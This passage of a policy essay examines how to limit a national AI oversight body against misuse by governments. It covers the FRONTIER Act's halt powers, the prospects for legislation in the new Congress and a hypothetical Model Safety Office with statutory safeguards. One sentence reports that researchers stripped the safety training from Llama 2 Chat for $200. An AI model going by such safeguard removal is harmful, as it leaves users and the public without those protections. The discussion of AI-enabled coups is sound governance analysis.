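A government can leave a treaty if it dislikes what the treaty's international inspectorate has become, but companies and citizens can't leave a national oversight body. The law that creates the body therefore has to set limits on it before anyone wants to break them.

### Limits that people have proposed

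Sastry and colleagues followed their 2024 warnings about compute governance with five guardrails:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not made for AI. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.
- Use privacy-preserving methods, and ask for no more information than the task needs.
- Control compute in advance only where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.
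- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write into statute whom regulators may regulate, what they may control and what they may ask for, and add court review, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and public reports.

All five depend on a government willing to keep them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, considers leaders who are unwilling. Forethought fears that a few people with sole access to very capable AI could seize power even in an established democracy. It wants rules that keep government AI out of party politics and stop any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. It also wants developers to share dangerous capabilities with auditors, AI safety institutes, and legislators from all major parties.

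On this view, an oversight body is both a safeguard and a risk. Its testers can notice a capability a company is hiding, but they also see new models before the public does, for up to thirty days under Trump's voluntary scheme. If only the president's staff hear the results, the scheme creates some of the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Sending the results to opposition legislators too would reduce that risk.

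Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It answers that changing some of them, such as contract terms, requires another party's consent, and that many would-be abusers are opportunists who act only if a chance is already there. That description fits the San Diego police, who began using streetlight cameras that the city had installed to study traffic, but not Pete Hegseth, who used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic and threatened to use a third.

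The Cato Institute wants limits on the government to be as urgent a priority as limits on the industry. It argues that no current law confines officials to the riskiest uses of AI, so a president could punish a company whose model seemed "too woke". Officials can easily avoid a limit that binds only one scheme. Trump's ban on mandatory licensing applied only to his new review framework, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), so it did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting Claude Fable under export law. When the department lifted the restriction, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

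### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed more detailed limits in July 2026. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the power would work like this:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The order expires after 45 days.
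2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.
4. Congress receives every order, and a report on the use of the power twice a year.

Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction, so this would be a large improvement. But the official who signed it would also hold the new power. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary also appoints the under secretary who would write the rules. The bill therefore relies on deadlines and courts and hardly at all on independence. That may be the better approach in the United States since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

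The bill has two gaps. Its procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but a later Secretary might instead cite foreign military users, as Lutnick did. The bill also relies on private auditors licensed by the under secretary. The licensing rules aim to keep auditors independent of the AI industry, but the under secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that new technology had made an auditor's methods obsolete. An official could use that ground to threaten an auditor who cleared a model from a company the official disfavoured.

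### What the new Congress might pass

The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026).

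Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. He thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" might win that many. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* is more cautious and gives the best odds to children's online safety and chip export controls.

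Several proposals would create new powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes (Lau and colleagues).

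A president has little reason to sign a bill that only limits his own officials. Such limits are more likely to become law in a bill he needs, such as the annual defence act. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends using the defence and intelligence bills for this reason, and Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre.

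Wiblin expects that after a shocking AI incident the public might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake, and that most of the legislators involved would know little about the subject. He therefore urges people who want stronger regulation to draft it now. The wartime census shows that the same advice applies to anyone who wants limits on the regulator.

### The Model Safety Office, with safeguards

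The imaginary Model Safety Office has so far had three duties and few restraints. The version below tests frontier models and maintains the register of large compute users, under rules that respond to earlier cases. It covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and anyone with enough chips for a frontier training run.

| Part | Rule | Case behind it |
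|---|---|---|
| Statute | Test only for help with biological or chemical weapons and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks; use the register only to find undeclared training runs | The two rulings on Anthropic |
| Statute | These limits override every general law on access to records | TraceTogether, Australian metadata |
| Statute | No other agency may restrict a model because of what it can do | Claude Fable |
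| Staffing | Five commissioners with staggered six-year terms, three chosen by the government and two by the opposition; a judge hears any dismissal before it takes effect | Lisa Cook, the Hungarian commissioner |
| Staffing | The office hires and pays its own testers, with nobody on loan from police or intelligence agencies | UNSCOM |
| Data | The register lists companies, sites and monthly totals, but no researchers; model weights stay with the developer | Corona-Warn-App |
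| Data | The office keeps logs of its own officials' searches for ten years | Rhineland-Palatinate's police |
| Approval | A block needs four commissioners and lapses after 45 days unless a judge extends it | The British double lock |
| Approval | A developer may release a model that the office has not finished testing after sixty days, unless a judge allows more time | The FBI, whose quick fixes followed outside deadlines and audits |
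| Publication | The office publishes its legal interpretations, its orders with reasons, and every outside request for its data; an interpretation has no force until published | Section 215, the secret Section 702 ruling |

The last rule needs no penalty or enforcer, because a company could ignore an order based on an unpublished interpretation and a court would uphold its refusal.

An office like this would also need enough staff on its first day. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the work the bill would give its new office, including writing rules for auditors and setting up confidential incident reporting. The required rules and reporting systems would all be due within 180 days. An understaffed office would probably borrow experts from companies or intelligence agencies, whatever lawmakers intended.

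### Five attempts at misuse

Suppose a new minister asks the office to test whether chatbots treat the governing party fairly. The first safeguard is the statute's purpose clause. Because it lists weapons and cyberattacks, a developer could refuse the test and sue, and a judge would have specific words to apply. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic suggests that the developer would win. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that the developer could lose if the clause included a looser phrase, such as "or other serious harms".

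The minister could also take the question elsewhere. The FTC already proposes to treat undisclosed ideological slant as deception. The US government requires the AI systems it buys to be ideologically neutral, and Forethought approves of that rule. An official who slips questions about vaccine policy into the secret biology test would be harder to catch. Only the outsider who holds the sealed copy of the questions could do it, and there is no record of how well such a reviewer would do.

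The first protection against a police request for the register is data minimisation, because the office would have little to hand over. The police would learn which companies run large jobs, and where, but not who works on them. Germany's Corona-Warn-App left the police with nothing to request. If the police had a warrant, the clause overriding other laws should stop them, as the census law stopped the FBI in 1980. Parliament could still amend the law to open the register, and the office's statute would not cover the cloud companies' billing records.

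Some police requests deserve an answer. If someone released an engineered pathogen, investigators would want to know who had recently trained a large biological model. The office could run that search itself and pass any match to a judge, without giving the police the register. But a list of crimes that justify a search can grow, and Singapore's list had seven categories when it became law.

A minister who wants to halt a model that competes with a friendly company's would first need an opposition nominee's support under the voting rule. The British double lock leaves it unclear how often a second approver stops an abuse when the paperwork is in order, but the office's approvers would at least be nominated by different parties.

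The 45-day limit caps the damage from an improper block but doesn't prevent it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could hold a model for 135 days (45, then 90 more) before having to make a new finding. The June order against Claude Fable had no expiry date but ended after 18 days. For a developer whose lead over competitors lasts a few months, even a short block does damage, and a later court victory would not restore the lost time. A court as quick as Lin's, which granted Anthropic an injunction within a month of the suit, would end an improper block before the 45 days ran out.

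Favouring a friendly company is harder to stop than targeting an unfriendly one, because nobody has to approve a lenient test. Publishing test dates and scores would let competitors complain, although they would have to guess why the treatment differed.

If the minister dismisses the director, who is one of the five commissioners, removal protection is the first safeguard to apply. Courts kept Lisa Cook in her post, but they did not do the same for members of the American privacy board and the FTC or for Hungary's commissioner. The court in Cook's case acted before she had to leave, so the hearing before a judge matters more than the list of permitted causes. After *Slaughter*, an American version of the office would probably have to rely on the four-vote rule instead of removal protection. Neither safeguard would stop a White House office from asking staff for informal reports, as one reportedly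 did at CAISSI.

A captured director still needs staff to carry out orders, and officials can refuse, as Doug O'Donnell did in 2025 when he was acting head of the IRS. Forethought warns that this check will weaken as AI systems replace officials, because nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. Its example is the South Korean commanders who refused orders in the 2024 constitutional crisis. An AI testing office would probably automate its work early, since models can run many of the tests. A director who controlled the models' instructions could then soften a test without needing staff to cooperate.

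Forethought proposes that governments log all their use of AI as official records, and that software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. For the office, this would mean sending the testing systems' instructions to an inspector general appointed by parliament. Sending them would be easy, but someone would have to read the instructions.

The last attempt is to change the rule that a chip enforces. The best safeguard is to deny the office this power, so its statute would allow only devices that sign statements about past computing. If a later parliament wanted chips that enforce rules, the first safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any change to those rules. There is almost no historical evidence on how well that would work, because Clipper ended before either key holder faced an improper request, and Apple never deployed its photo scanner.

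A chip could also enforce a delay by accepting a new rule only 180 days after the office published the rule's hash, which would give companies and courts time to object. Chips already installed would keep enforcing the delay even if the law changed. But urgent security repairs cannot wait 180 days, so engineers would have to separate repairs from new rules reliably enough that nobody could disguise a new rule as a repair.

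### The wall

Rules that keep information within one purpose can also keep it from people who urgently need it. Before 2001, American courts generally allowed wiretaps without an ordinary criminal warrant only if the main purpose was gathering foreign intelligence. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for what FBI intelligence agents could tell criminal prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. Agents came to believe they could not share intelligence even with criminal investigators in the same bureau, and called the barrier "the wall".

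In late August 2001 the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, inside the United States. A criminal investigator in New York who was working on the bombing of the USS Cole asked to join the search, but an FBI analyst told him that the rules forbade it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she was wrong, because he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case. It thought that a larger and different search might have found Mihdhar and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot, though nobody can know whether it would have.

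The staff's beliefs about the written rules did more harm here than the rules themselves. The Model Safety Office would invite the same mistake, because its statute threatens to punish anyone who shares the wrong file. The statute should also require staff to report any evidence of a planned attack that falls within the office's purposes, and a duty lawyer should answer questions about sharing within a day. Congress removed the wall after the attacks, and by 2020 the FBI had the opposite problem of too many improper searches.

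### Thresholds that go out of date

A narrow statute also becomes outdated as technology changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise laws that apply to models above a fixed amount of training compute. California's failed bill SB 1047 set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and critics expected it to cover far more than frontier models as compute became cheaper. Legislators then added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to their spending on AI research or compute, partly because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it.

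The Model Safety Office uses company spending for this reason, but that measure misses dangers that cost little to create. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold for biological models at $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. An office that followed the first guardrail and ignored small-scale computing would need other agencies, such as those that screen orders for synthetic DNA, to cover these risks.

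The FRONTIER Act lets officials narrow its reach by raising its thresholds through regulation, but only Congress can lower them. Officials must review the thresholds every two years, and a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Barring officials from lowering the thresholds is good protection against mission creep, but it could leave dangerous models uncovered. If the compute needed for a given dangerous ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

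Requiring many parties to agree makes updates slower still. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that its inspectors routinely monitor, and one member's objection can stop the quick procedure for changing the lists. Members first added chemicals in 2019, a year after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty had been in effect for 22 years by then, and a Russian chemist had publicly described the Novichoks in the 1990s.

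The office could lower its threshold by a vote of four commissioners, and the change would lapse after two years unless parliament confirmed it. This would let the office keep up with the technology, but it would also give officials some power to widen their reach.

### Welcome secondary uses

Some new uses of data collected for another purpose are plainly good. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs seismic and underwater sound stations around the world to detect nuclear explosions. The stations also detect the earthquakes that cause tsunamis. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the organisation began sending data to warning centres on a trial basis in 2005, and its member states made the arrangement permanent in November 2006.

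A strict ban on secondary use would have kept that data from the warning centres. The change did little harm because member states agreed to it openly, the data went to centres that UNESCO recognised, and records of ground movement reveal almost nothing about individuals. A similar exception would be reasonable for the Model Safety Office if parliament approved each new recipient by name, the office published the terms, and nobody was allowed to use the data against the people or companies that supplied it.

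Applying the exception would still require judgment. Knowing where large data centres will draw power would help electricity planners, but it would also help a saboteur. The office might give planners regional totals without the addresses, which would be enough for most planning but would serve some of it poorly.

### Should an elected government be free to redirect the office?

A government that has just won an election can reasonably ask why it should follow its predecessor's list of purposes. In one exit poll, 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The legislators who wrote the first list had no better mandate and may have chosen badly. An office that tested AI only for weapons risks while voters worried about children's safety or jobs would be well protected from repurposing but of little use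 to them.

This objection supports letting parliament change the body's purpose more than it supports letting ministers do so. Safeguards that stop a director from stretching a definition or quietly sending a file to another agency still let the legislature amend the law, but make it debate the change in public. Some amendments should face extra obstacles. Companies and researchers hand over information on stated terms, so a new purpose should apply only to data collected after the change. Eurodac's amendments did not ensure this. Amendments that let the body judge chatbots' political answers also need extra obstacles, because that power could help a government win the next election, when voters should be able to reverse its choices.

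Legislators could make widening the mandate harder in three ways.

| Device | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A new power ends unless parliament renews it | A justified power can lapse during a deadlock |
| Supermajority | Widening the mandate takes, say, two-thirds | One-third can block a needed change, and industry has fewer members to persuade |
| Delayed effect | A new power starts months later, or after the next election | The office cannot respond to a sudden danger |

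Supermajority rules are often weaker than they look, because an ordinary parliament usually cannot bind its successors. A British law of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to agree to most early elections. In 2019 MPs three times fell short of that number, then passed a one-off act by simple majority to hold an election that December. Such a rule would hold only in a constitution, or in a treaty that other countries must agree to change. The OPCW's requirement of two-thirds of members voting was binding, and supporters of the 2018 change met it.

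The US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. If the same rule applied to the Model Safety Office, any powers a government gave it would take effect only after the next election, when the government's opponents might be in office. That is a good reason for restraint, but a government confident of winning would ignore it. Like the British rule, a delay set in ordinary law would last only until a majority repealed it, though the repeal would at least show the public that the government was in a hurry.

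Sunset clauses have the best record of the three, because one made census records confidential again after the war. They should apply to added powers and not to the office, or opponents could abolish the office by not renewing it. They also need to end the activity when the law ends, which did not happen when Section 702 expired.

Expiry does not undo harm that officials do in the meantime, as when they gave census names to the Treasury in 1943. An emergency amendment could therefore let the office test for a new danger immediately, for a year at most, while keeping the existing register closed to other agencies. A frightened parliament could repeal that protection too, but it would have to do so explicitly.
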